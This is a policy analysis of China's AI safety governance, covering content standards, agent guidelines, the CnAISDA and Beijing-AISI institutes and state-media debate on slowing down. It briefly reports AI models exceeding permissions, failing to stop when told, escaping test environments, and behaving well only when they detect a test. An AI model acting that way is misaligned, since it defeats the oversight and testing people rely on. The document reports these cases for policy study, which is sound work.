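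The standard is formally only a recommendation, but a company that ignores it risks failing the CAC's compulsory assessment. Singer and Sheehan report that the CAC registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Under the separate rules on recommendation algorithms, companies that fail to comply risk fines, suspension and, at worst, criminal liability, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. How carefully companies do the work after filing is harder to know. CSET (2025) found it unclear how closely they would follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

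About forty organisations drafted the standard, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and Baidu. Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation also took part, but BAAI is not listed. The standard lists its main drafters by name, which makes it better evidence than the framework's acknowledgements. The main drafters include Zhang Linghan, who led one of the scholars' draft AI laws, but not Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan or any of the other Beijing safety researchers. Some of these researchers may have sent in comments on the standard, which Chinese chatbot companies test against, but none had a leading part in writing it.

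### No required test for weapons or loss of control

No known binding national rule requires developers to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or whether it could escape human control. The main texts differ in legal force and subject.

| Text | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | A security assessment covering content, fairness, rights and reliability |
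| Content standard (2025) | Formally a recommendation, but supports compulsory filing | Tests of answers against 31 risks |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (amended 2025) | Binding, but sets no detailed duties for companies | More risk prevention and supervision by the state |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024–2026) | Voluntary | Countermeasures against many risks, including weapons and loss of control |
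| Opinions on AI agents (2026) | Government policy, with no penalties of its own | Work on "operational loss of control"; testing in sensitive sectors |
| Company safety commitments (2024 and 2025) | Voluntary | Testing before release and assessment of misuse |

The Cybersecurity Law is the most authoritative of these. For now, a developer could comply with it without running any new tests, but it could matter later. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* points out that Article 20 gives regulators a statutory basis for more specific AI rules.

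A company might include questions about explosives or poisons in its question bank, since promoting terrorism is one of the listed risks. But those questions would test whether the chatbot produces forbidden text. Testing whether a model gives a would-be attacker more help than a search engine would takes specialists and a different kind of experiment.

Zhang and colleagues also concluded that China's rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophe. They think regulators could build on the existing system by requiring "frontier safety policies", in which a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, which results would be alarming, and what precautions it would then take. California has required its largest AI developers to publish such policies since January 2026. Co-author Geng Hong of Fudan University appears to be among the named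 drafters of the content standard, so the proposal may come partly from someone with inside knowledge of the present system.

Zhang and colleagues take the numerical thresholds in the content standard as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards based on what a model can do. This seems optimistic, because the CAC can tolerate a chatbot that gives a politically awkward answer one time in ten, but nobody should accept that failure rate for instructions on making a nerve agent. A bank of questions is also a poor way to catch a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, a behavior TC260 described in the latest version of its framework.

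The 2023 measures also exempt research and in-house use, so a Chinese company could have an accident like OpenAI's at Hugging Face before it had to file anything.

### Growth comes first

The government's plans for AI are far more specific about adoption than about catastrophic risk. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) gives the target as an adoption rate above 70 per cent by 2027 for new-generation devices, AI agents and similar applications.

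Local officials had begun setting AI industry targets before the plan came out. Liaoning, a province in the industrial north-east, aimed to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Officials can report progress on targets like this to their superiors, but they have no equivalent figure for the number of models tested for dangerous abilities.

The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, has similar priorities. Cao's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the Party's recommendations for the plan emphasised technological progress, particularly in AI, but also called for stronger law, ethical guidelines and security measures in science. In July 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, set out five aims for the AI industry during this period. The first was to speed up domestic innovation in models, computing power and data, according to Sina's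 *国家发改委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026).

Party circles often justify this order of priorities with the saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security (*anquan*). Anyone who accepts this will see delaying a Chinese model as a danger in itself, because it could leave China weaker than the United States. A scientist who asks for a delay on grounds of *anquan* can therefore meet an objection on the same grounds.

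However, people who use the saying don't necessarily oppose regulation. Zhang Linghan used it as the title of an analysis of Chinese AI policy, and her group's draft law would have imposed heavy duties on developers of "critical AI".

Catastrophic risk also competes with other worries about AI. In early 2026, Sheehan asked about a dozen people who inform Chinese AI policy to rank the risks of the coming decade, and reported the results in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. Misinformation and job losses virtually tied for first, far ahead of the other risks, which included catastrophic risk. Two years earlier, a similar group had ranked job losses sixth out of seven. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, but official documents moved in the same direction.

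Concern about jobs led to practical steps fairly quickly. The AI+ plan called for assessments of AI's risks to employment, and a couple of months later a standards body finalised guidance on how to do them, though the assessments are not compulsory. Loss of control, by contrast, has been in TC260's framework since 2024 but has no known standard of its own.

Sheehan traces much of the change to an online outcry in 2024 over driverless taxis in Wuhan, where a taxi company accused technology firms of taking drivers' livelihoods. Much as with the delivery riders, officials noticed job losses because the public was angry about something it could see.

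### Singer and Sheehan's policy cycle

Singer and Sheehan offer a broader explanation for when Beijing regulates AI strictly. In their account, China's leaders use technology to drive growth when they feel behind, and reassert control when they feel strong and the economy can bear it.

They divide the years since 2017 into four periods. Until early 2020 the leadership thought China was catching up, so it invested heavily and regulated little. Then Chinese companies came to dominate facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic. The state cracked down on its technology companies, fining Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and the CAC wrote its rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

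The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 ended that confidence. China's economic growth had fallen to about 3 per cent, American export controls threatened its chip supplies, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. The CAC softened its generative AI rules, and the government put off a national AI law.

The fourth period began when DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. For the first time, the two conditions conflicted, because the leaders' renewed confidence in AI favored tighter control while the weak economy favored looser control. Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tightening. Provincial authorities reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers, and some of the company's staff reportedly handed in their passports. Singer and Sheehan were less sure how far the leadership would tighten control while growth was disappointing.

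The theory fits the binding rules well, but there are only four periods in eight years to test it on, and Singer and Sheehan worked out the pattern after seeing most of the events. It fits the official texts on catastrophic risk less well. The Third Plenum's clause on AI oversight and TC260's first framework both date from 2024, when, according to the theory, the leadership was still loosening control. Something other than confidence must have led officials to include those risks, and the Beijing researchers and the foreign summits are both good candidates. Neither text placed an immediate burden on any company, which may be why officials could adopt them during a drive for growth.

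A return to control would not necessarily give the researchers what they want, either. Both times that Singer and Sheehan saw the state tighten control, it targeted content, data, monopolies and the movements of valuable staff. A government can impose such controls without examining what AI models can do.

### AI in the national emergency plan

The national emergency plan of February 2025 is one of the better signs that officials have begun to think about AI disasters. It lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, among the fields that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes, which the researchers define as events that would cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

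That may be right, but the same list includes network data security, and data leaks seldom kill or injure anyone. AI's place on the list shows that officials expect AI incidents serious enough to need national planning, but not that they had in mind a model escaping control.

TC260 worked out some of the details in a September 2025 guide to generative AI emergencies. The guide covers incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and sorts them into ten categories and four levels of severity. It advises companies to prepare for incidents, monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically, respond quickly, and review their performance afterwards. The guide is not binding, but companies could also use its procedure if a model began to resist its operators.

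The legislature amended the Emergency Response Law on 6 November 2026, along with fourteen other laws. Xinhua did not link the change to AI.

### The guidelines on AI agents

Three agencies came closer to telling companies what to do about loss of control in the opinions on AI agents they issued in May 2026. An agent can make payments, delete files or operate machinery, so its mistakes do more direct damage than a chatbot's.

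Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation of the framework. The three agencies want to divide decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with permission, and those it may make alone. They also want users to always have the final say. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply rules on filing, testing and product recalls. In entertainment and office work, companies would mostly assess themselves.

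The implementation opinions cannot by themselves force a company to recall a product. Chinese law allows only statutes, regulations and formal ministry rules to establish administrative penalties, and implementation opinions are none of these. Officials use them to direct government departments and to let companies know what to expect. Much of the wording is also tentative, with officials asked to "explore" an evaluation system for agent security and to "encourage" industry associations to write their own rules. Trivium China described the document as laying the groundwork for regulation.

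News reports have sometimes made the guidelines sound stricter than they are. The Straits Times carried a report that they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. In the translation, that passage is part of a list of technologies China should develop. It sets no deadline and specifies no consequences for developers who ignore it.

The agencies also wanted to promote growth. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presented the opinions as part of the AI+ drive, and the CAC called them a "concrete measure" for carrying it out. Zeng opposes letting AI make decisions for people, but the agencies accepted that agents will make some decisions on their own and set out to define which ones.

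Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts think the more frightening stories about agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. They think people can always cap an agent's computing power, limit its credit or shut it down. Such limits would stop many ordinary failures but would be less reliable against a system that could find flaws in the software enforcing them, as the models that broke out of test environments in 2026 did.

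The strictest measures in the opinions also depend on where a company uses an agent, not on how capable its model is. A hospital's scheduling assistant could face more checks than a far more powerful system that writes software in an office. This approach makes sense for preventing hospital accidents, but it could miss the systems that most worry Zeng and Yao.

### What companies have promised and published

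In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments organised by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before releasing them, keep testing them afterwards and fix the problems they found. The tests were to include alignment checks and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Zeng's seat on the alliance's governance committee may have given him access to these companies, but it does not show that he helped write the commitments.

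Scott Singer saw the commitments as a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on the need for safeguards. China Media Project was sceptical. Ten of the seventeen signatories had also contributed to the content standard, so they may have understood "safety" largely as the CAC does. A company with that understanding could meet its red-teaming commitment by testing how its chatbot answers political questions, such as those about Taiwan.

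An updated version in July 2025 weakened that interpretation a little. Signatories now promised to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in "high-risk scenarios". Five more companies signed. Zhang and colleagues thought the new wording might refer to catastrophic misuse, but the passage they quote does not name biological weapons or any other specific danger.

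Little published evidence shows that companies have kept such promises. Concordia AI found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. The others may have run tests and kept the results private, as DeepSeek reportedly did. It can be reasonable to keep a test secret if it reveals how to carry out an attack, but a company could still publish what it tested for and whether the model passed.

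Other organisations have done some of the work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed template policy for developers, covering cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that approached a "yellow line" would get extra safeguards, and one that crossed a "red line" could face limits on release or further development. In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It rated two high risk, and one of its concerns was how often untrained people could use a model to produce complete attack code. The expertise to test models for dangerous abilities therefore exists inside the Chinese system, at a body close to the government.

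However, companies did not have to undergo anything like it before release. One of the year's most important safety findings about a Chinese model came from abroad, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British test environment.

### The promised AI law

A national AI law could make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. Officials mentioned such a law more often in 2026, but their promises alternated between research and legislation. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on the subject, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). The State Council's agenda for the year, published in May, included accelerating comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).

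On 31 July the planning commission listed its plans for innovation, applications and new companies, then said it would speed up the AI law. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported that the commission wanted AI to be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. A few weeks later a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into legislation, which sounded closer to the justice minister's promise in March than to the commission's statement.

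The planning commission made its latest promise on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng said that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Nearly all of this was already on the State Council's agenda in May. The main addition appears to be a plan for safety standards and ethical norms covering the whole life cycle of AI.

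At the same briefing, Wang said that several AI safety incidents had occurred worldwide that year and that a Chinese model had helped deal with one of them. This was probably the break-in at Hugging Face, which used a model from Zhipu (now also known as Z.ai) to analyse the attack. Wang cited the incidents in calling on countries to share warnings and develop safety standards together, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026).

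The legislature put AI on its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, but no official draft of a comprehensive law is public. Academics are still publishing their own proposals, including one from a group at Zhejiang University in October 2026. The promised life-cycle standards could matter to the Beijing researchers if the drafters take "life cycle" literally, because a model's life cycle includes training and internal testing, which the filing system largely leaves to the companies.

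## How the safety institutes are set up and whom they address

In Britain and the United States, government AI safety institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. China's counterpart, CnAISDA, does not test models itself. It mainly talks to other countries' institutes, so it is probably the best evidence for the signalling interpretation. A second body, Zeng Yi's Beijing-AISI, tests models but answers to a city government.

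### From a conference panel to a launch in Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Singer and colleagues found no sign that China would follow until BAAI's annual conference in June 2024. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, was on a panel there, and several Chinese panellists responded warmly to the idea of a Chinese institute. BAAI was a natural place for the discussion. Its most important contribution to AI safety was probably promoting international cooperation, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies whose work is similar to the institutes'.

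ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* pointed out that several government-linked institutions in China were already doing the work of a safety institute, but none officially represented the country. Over the following months, people in the field argued about what form a national institute should take and who should lead it. One group set up an institute in Shanghai in July, and Beijing-AISI opened in September. Websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute.

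Zeng made the most visible bid. He had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in a September speech at the United Nations he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. The second name is a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA later used. Zeng may have known of an official plan, or he may have been trying to claim the role before it was settled. In early November, experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its institute, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

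Beijing-AISI was not among the eight member institutions on the list CnAISDA published in February 2025. The list did include the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng was then a professor, and CnAISDA's website later featured Zeng himself among its leaders.

The timing of CnAISDA's debut suggests that foreign events mattered a good deal. In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. The network's ten founding members included Kenya and Singapore but not China, although individual Chinese experts attended some sessions. DigiChina thought China was left out at least partly because it had no such institute. It also reported speculation that officials had delayed announcing one for fear of embarrassment if the network did not invite it. CnAISDA made its debut at a side event of the next large gathering,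 the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025.

Xue Lan chaired CnAISDA's launch. He introduced it as China's equivalent of a safety institute, which would represent China in talks with other safety institutes, according to his own Institute for AI International Governance. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing was in Paris as Xi Jinping's special envoy, but the government delegation kept a fairly low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*. Fu Ying did much of the publicity, although CnAISDA's website did not mention her.

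The organisers had chosen a bad time. At the same summit, US Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. A month later the US government added BAAI, one of the eight members, to its Entity List, which restricts American trade with listed organisations. In June 2025 the US institute dropped "safety" from its name.

### What CnAISDA has and lacks

| Feature | In 2025 | Latest known position |
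|---|---|---|
| Staff and budget | No sign of its own | No known announcement of either |
| Website | English only | Online in April 2026; no known report of a Chinese version |
| Model testing | Left to the members | Members presented their own work in July 2026 |
| Members | Eight institutions | The same eight |
| Stated role | Representing China in talks with foreign institutes | The same, plus research on testing and work on standards |

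The British institute began with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University. Later in 2025, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the same three writers as the Carnegie study, reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website.

CnAISDA's structure as a network is much weaker evidence, because Canada, France and India also spread the work of a safety institute among existing organisations. Safety institutes also vary widely. According to ChinaTalk, the European Union's AI Office has acted as one by representing the EU, although it is a regulator that does almost no research. Unlike the AI Office, CnAISDA has no legal powers, and it also has no laboratories.

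Singer and colleagues thought the network let the government avoid choosing a winner among rival institutions. The member that most surprised them was the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry and has little connection with AI. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. It may be there to provide administrative help, or to represent development interests among so many people concerned with safety.

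The organisers also named CnAISDA differently for different readers, putting "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggested that this emphasises safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. But a Chinese official would probably find nothing odd about the Chinese name, because balancing development and security is one of Xi's main themes. The reversal shows that the organisers had foreign readers in mind, but not that they hid their concerns from Chinese ones.

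The document they handed out in Paris is a better test because it had full texts in both languages, and the differences between them are small. Both versions include the most alarming idea, that AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. The English calls for "early warning thresholds" for such systems, while the Chinese calls only for early warning. In the opening paragraph, the English says that countries want to cooperate on "AI safety and governance", and the Chinese adds development.

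The idea that advanced AI might be hard to control was also becoming less popular abroad. Neither France nor India discussed it when announcing their own institutes in January 2025. If the Chinese organisers had only wanted to please their hosts in Paris, they could have left it out too. More likely, Yao, Xue and the others wrote what they believed, and the government supported them for its own reasons. This fits the milder version of the signalling reading.

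CnAISDA is still active. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes a meeting it organised on 18 July 2026 on testing advanced AI and protecting critical infrastructure. More than 70 people came, including science officials from foreign embassies and members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. Yao opened the meeting by describing three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He also presented his Tsinghua team's latest work on automated testing, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory explained a way of grading how mature an organisation's safety work is.

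By then the members had technical work to show. The audience that evening was largely the one CnAISDA was set up to reach, but a foreign official deciding whether to work with Chinese testers would have learned more there than at the launch in Paris.

### What is known about government backing

Fu wrote in 2025 that CnAISDA was "established with government support". An official from the planning commission has since confirmed this publicly, according to AI Frontiers. Some members, such as CAICT and BAAI, are also close to the state.

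This is good evidence that the government approved of CnAISDA. Without permission, a Chinese body would be unlikely to keep telling foreign governments for more than a year that it represents China. But the government could approve of CnAISDA without committing any resources to it, and the government has not published any decision creating CnAISDA, funding it or assigning it to a ministry. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that its patron might be the planning commission, which also runs the plan to spread AI through the economy.

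The vagueness could suit both the scientists and the government. Scientists can speak more freely to foreigners if they are not officials, and the government can ignore anything the scientists agree to.

### Beijing-AISI

Beijing-AISI has a clearer but lower place in the government. The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it, according to Beijing Normal University, one of the institute's partners. It has brought in research teams from Beijing Normal, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Tsinghua and CAICT. It also works with half a dozen companies, including RealAI, an AI security firm. The institute aims to connect safety research with industry self-regulation and government oversight, share what it learns with other cities and provinces, and amplify "China's voice" abroad.

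Most of this would be of little interest to a foreign diplomat, and an institute set up only for show would not need partnerships with local testing companies or a programme for other provinces. But the institute reports to an economic bureau, not the CAC, so it has no direct channel to the officials who decide whether a chatbot may go on the market.

The institute also tests models with its ForesightSafety Bench, which includes simulated operating systems and databases where a model can use tools and take actions. Some models exceeded their permissions, and some did not stop when a human told them to. These are early, limited forms of the problem that worries Zeng, and a content test would miss them because the model's text might contain nothing objectionable.

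Paul Triolo, in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), described a division of labour between China's two main AI cities, Shanghai and Beijing. He thought Shanghai was building much of the infrastructure for testing models, while Zeng's institute and Tsinghua in Beijing were working out which risks to test for and why. The work in Beijing could matter a great deal if a regulator took up the results. No known rule requires developers to submit models to Beijing-AISI or to change those that do badly in its tests.

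### The World Internet Conference report

Zeng's latest large project has an international audience. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-run forum, published Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the first of a planned annual series. The three co-lead a safety programme under the conference's AI committee. Zeng and his colleagues at Beijing-AISI and Renmin University did much of the writing, with staff from the conference. People from many organisations, including Alibaba's cloud company, Baidu, Huawei and CAICT, contributed material or comments. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is at the University of Cambridge, had also inaugurated an international research network on AI in 2025, at a meeting of science organisations from the Belt and Road region, as Beijing Normal University (2025) reported.

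Qiao and colleagues addressed governments, international organisations, companies and research institutions anywhere in the world. They made five main recommendations:

- Testers in different countries should make their results comparable, for example by running joint tests and agreeing how to describe the conditions.
- Outsiders should be able to check whether companies have kept their safety promises.
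- Countries and companies should report accidents and near misses to one another, and practise responding together.
- Developers should release open models in stages according to the risk of misuse, and a person should confirm an agent's high-impact actions.
- Richer countries should help others get testing tools that they can use and maintain themselves.

They suggested that governments consider a company's safety record when buying AI. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before release, and said the results could justify delaying the release.

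They wrote that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee that it can control superintelligence, and that people should approach its development "cautiously" until its safety has been established. This is much milder than some of Zeng's own positions. MIRI notes that in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The document had dozens of contributors, many from companies that build AI, so it was unlikely to repeat that demand. The document also treats fraud, false information and failures in critical systems as more pressing at present than catastrophic risks.

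The recommendations would affect Chinese developers if Beijing adopted them, but they are not aimed at Beijing in particular. Qiao and colleagues assessed how well 24 countries, including China, were prepared for the risks of advanced AI, and warned against treating the results as a ranking. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents or for controlling how companies deploy risky systems. The written analysis compares countries grouped by income and does not identify what any one government should fix. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent any country's position.

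Such diplomatic language is easier for a Chinese forum to publish. The report gives Zeng a text with the names of large Chinese companies on it, which he could show to a ministry. So far, though, the report is better evidence that the party-state will sponsor his work for an international audience than that any Chinese agency intends to act on it.

### Has the World AI Cooperation Organization replaced CnAISDA?

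In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body Premier Li Qiang had proposed two months earlier, was "set to replace" CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Geopolitechs expected the CAC to keep administering China's domestic rules while the new body represented China and its allies abroad.

Twenty-nine countries founded the organisation on 16 July 2026, with headquarters in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but no major Western democracy. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, the UN secretary-general attended, and Xi promoted the organisation in his speech the next day. CnAISDA has never received comparable attention from the leadership.

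But the new organisation had not replaced CnAISDA, which held its evening meeting in the same city two days after the signing. The two also do different things. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference, described the new organisation as a project to help developing countries with AI infrastructure and skills. Governments join it by signing a treaty. CnAISDA brings Chinese scientists together with foreign specialists, many of them from countries that have stayed out of the new organisation. A British official who wants to discuss how to test a model for hacking ability would still have more reason to contact Tsinghua.

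The position could change, because Xue wants the organisation to work on catastrophic risks such as loss of control. If its members agree, it would take over much of CnAISDA's subject, though without the American and British testers. Qiao and colleagues included the new organisation in their survey of international efforts but not CnAISDA. They were describing intergovernmental bodies, so the omission means little on its own, but it is striking in a report co-led by one of CnAISDA's leaders.

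Direct talks between governments may be a more serious rival to CnAISDA. It was most useful when Chinese and American officials had no regular way to discuss AI, but the two governments have since agreed to hold their own dialogue. Private channels also existed long before CnAISDA. Fu's centre at Tsinghua has worked with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since October 2019, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The scientists could still prepare the technical side of official talks, but they would be assisting diplomats instead of speaking for China themselves.

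### Whether standing abroad brings influence at home

CnAISDA largely fits the signalling reading. Its founders launched it abroad, published its website in English and gave it no domestic powers. Singer and colleagues accepted that the government probably gave its support mainly to take part in international discussions, but they thought the researchers could still benefit from that support at home.

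On this account, the leadership wants China represented at foreign meetings and needs credible people to send. The scientists who go gain political capital and learn more about how other countries test AI. They can use both to argue for stronger safety measures in China. Any real effect would therefore come through Tsinghua, CAICT and the other members, and it would matter less if CnAISDA had no staff of its own.

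Their best example is the safety commitments that Chinese companies signed in December 2024, which closely followed those that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May. This shows that a foreign idea can reach Chinese companies in a form they will accept. But the companies signed two months before CnAISDA launched, so its standing abroad cannot have been the reason.

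The World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 was a fairer test of CnAISDA's influence at home. Singer and colleagues had written in June that it would give an early indication of how seriously the top leaders took the risks of advanced AI, and whether concrete commitments followed. Li used his speech to back the World AI Cooperation Organization. Companies issued an updated version of their promises under CnAISDA's name, but DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, did not sign this one, according to AI Frontiers. CnAISDA had gained a small role in domestic self-regulation, but without the support of DeepSeek, the company whose success had most impressed the leadership.

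Work aimed at foreigners could also take the place of action at home. When the Third Plenum called for an AI safety oversight system in 2024, many observers took this as a hint of an institute that would test advanced models in China. Seven months later, a network for talking to foreigners appeared instead. A government that can send a "safety institute" to summits may feel less pressure to create one that can inspect its own companies.

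There is no direct evidence that officials reasoned this way. TC260 kept expanding its risk framework after CnAISDA's launch, and neither the CAC nor the industry ministry is known to have dropped a plan for a testing body because CnAISDA existed. Oversight may instead be developing through standards and existing agencies.

Triolo thought foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute, because Beijing was building a network of laboratories, standards bodies and research centres. Some members of this network do work inside China that CnAISDA does not. CAICT, for instance, has invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. This is evidence against the view that all the institutes are only for show. But Triolo found little public evidence that even the Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps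 the most capable tester in the country, could demand to see another developer's model before release, or that its findings automatically affected what regulators approved.

Graylin heard at the same conference that Chinese AI companies generally treat safety as following rules rather than as a research priority of their own. If that is right, an institute whose tests are voluntary will learn least about the companies that prefer not to know their results.

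## What state media print about catastrophic risk and slowing down

In February 2026 Zeng Yi told a commentator from the *People's Daily* that it would be better to slow down a little on superintelligence and make it safe first. No known Chinese rule or plan requires this. That September the foreign ministry answered an American proposal for a slowdown by complaining about "fearmongering". Two months later *Qiushi* published its warning that AI could threaten human survival.

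State media carried all three statements, so they give some idea of which parts of the researchers' case officials will tolerate and which parts officials will also repeat. But the outlets differ in authority and readership.

| Outlet | Who runs it | Main readers | What it published on AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qiushi* | The Party's Central Committee | Officials and Party theorists | The warning about human survival |
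| *People's Daily* | The Party's Central Committee | Officials across the country | One of its commentators interviewed Zeng |
| *China Cyberspace* | The CAC | Regulators and technology companies | An essay by the minister of state security |
| *Global Times* | The *People's Daily* | The general public, and foreigners in its English edition | Replies to the American proposal |
| *China Daily* | The state | Foreigners | Zeng's interview in English |

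The speaker matters at least as much as the outlet. A foreign ministry spokesman gives the government's position, and a minister who signs an essay speaks at least for his ministry. A scientist in an interview speaks for himself, although an editor has allowed his views to be published.

### Zeng's case for slowing down

China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) contains excerpts from Zeng's interview with Peng Fei, the *People's Daily* commentator. Zeng distinguished artificial general intelligence from superintelligence. He called artificial general intelligence a tool with broad uses, and said superintelligence would resemble a living thing, with its own consciousness and with thoughts that people might not understand. This distinction let him urge caution about superintelligence without opposing the AI that the government wants in factories and offices.

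He argued that if a superintelligent system's goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. He thought engineers could deal with privacy leaks and disinformation by repeatedly attacking, repairing and retesting a model. But he expected the current method of teaching models human values, training them on people's ratings of their answers, to fail with superintelligence. Ideally, he said, a superintelligent system would develop empathy and moral intuition by itself.

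Zeng therefore wanted safety to be the "first priority" in developing superintelligence, and told developers not to weaken safeguards for fear of making a model less capable. TC260's latest framework, by contrast, gives first priority to innovation and development. Zeng also wanted an international institution to coordinate AI governance, and said that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development. He waited until the end to say that it was better to "slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety", and did not say who should slow down, by how much, or who would check.

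The interview followed an international open letter that called for a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. *China Daily*'s introduction says some scientists, including AI pioneers, had supported the letter, but it names no signatories. Zeng's request to slow down a bit was much milder than a prohibition, and he surrounded it with praise for Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

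The editors added that the views did not necessarily represent those of *China Daily*. Newspapers routinely attach such disclaimers to opinion articles, so this one is not a sign of official displeasure, but it does mean that the interview can't be quoted as government policy. The editors also filed it under "From the Press", a heading for material from other publications, which suggests that a Chinese version came first. If so, Zeng was also addressing Chinese readers. The English headline, "Better slow than sorry", gives his closing remark more prominence than it has in the interview.

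### The reply to Amodei

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, which he said would eventually require cooperation with China. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger", and asked the US government to keep China from obtaining advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay two days later, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. The *Global Times* had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry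 described it as further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". Stan noted that the ministry was treating a businessman's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. President Trump had played down the calls for a slowdown the day before.

These replies are weaker evidence of opposition to a slowdown than they first appear, because Amodei had combined a slowdown with measures to hold China back. Chen (2026) wrote in the *Global Times* article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China. A Chinese official could reject that offer without having a view on whether superintelligence is dangerous. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said that, from Beijing's side, it was unclear what cooperation on safety would look like if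 the Americans also restricted China's access to computing power.

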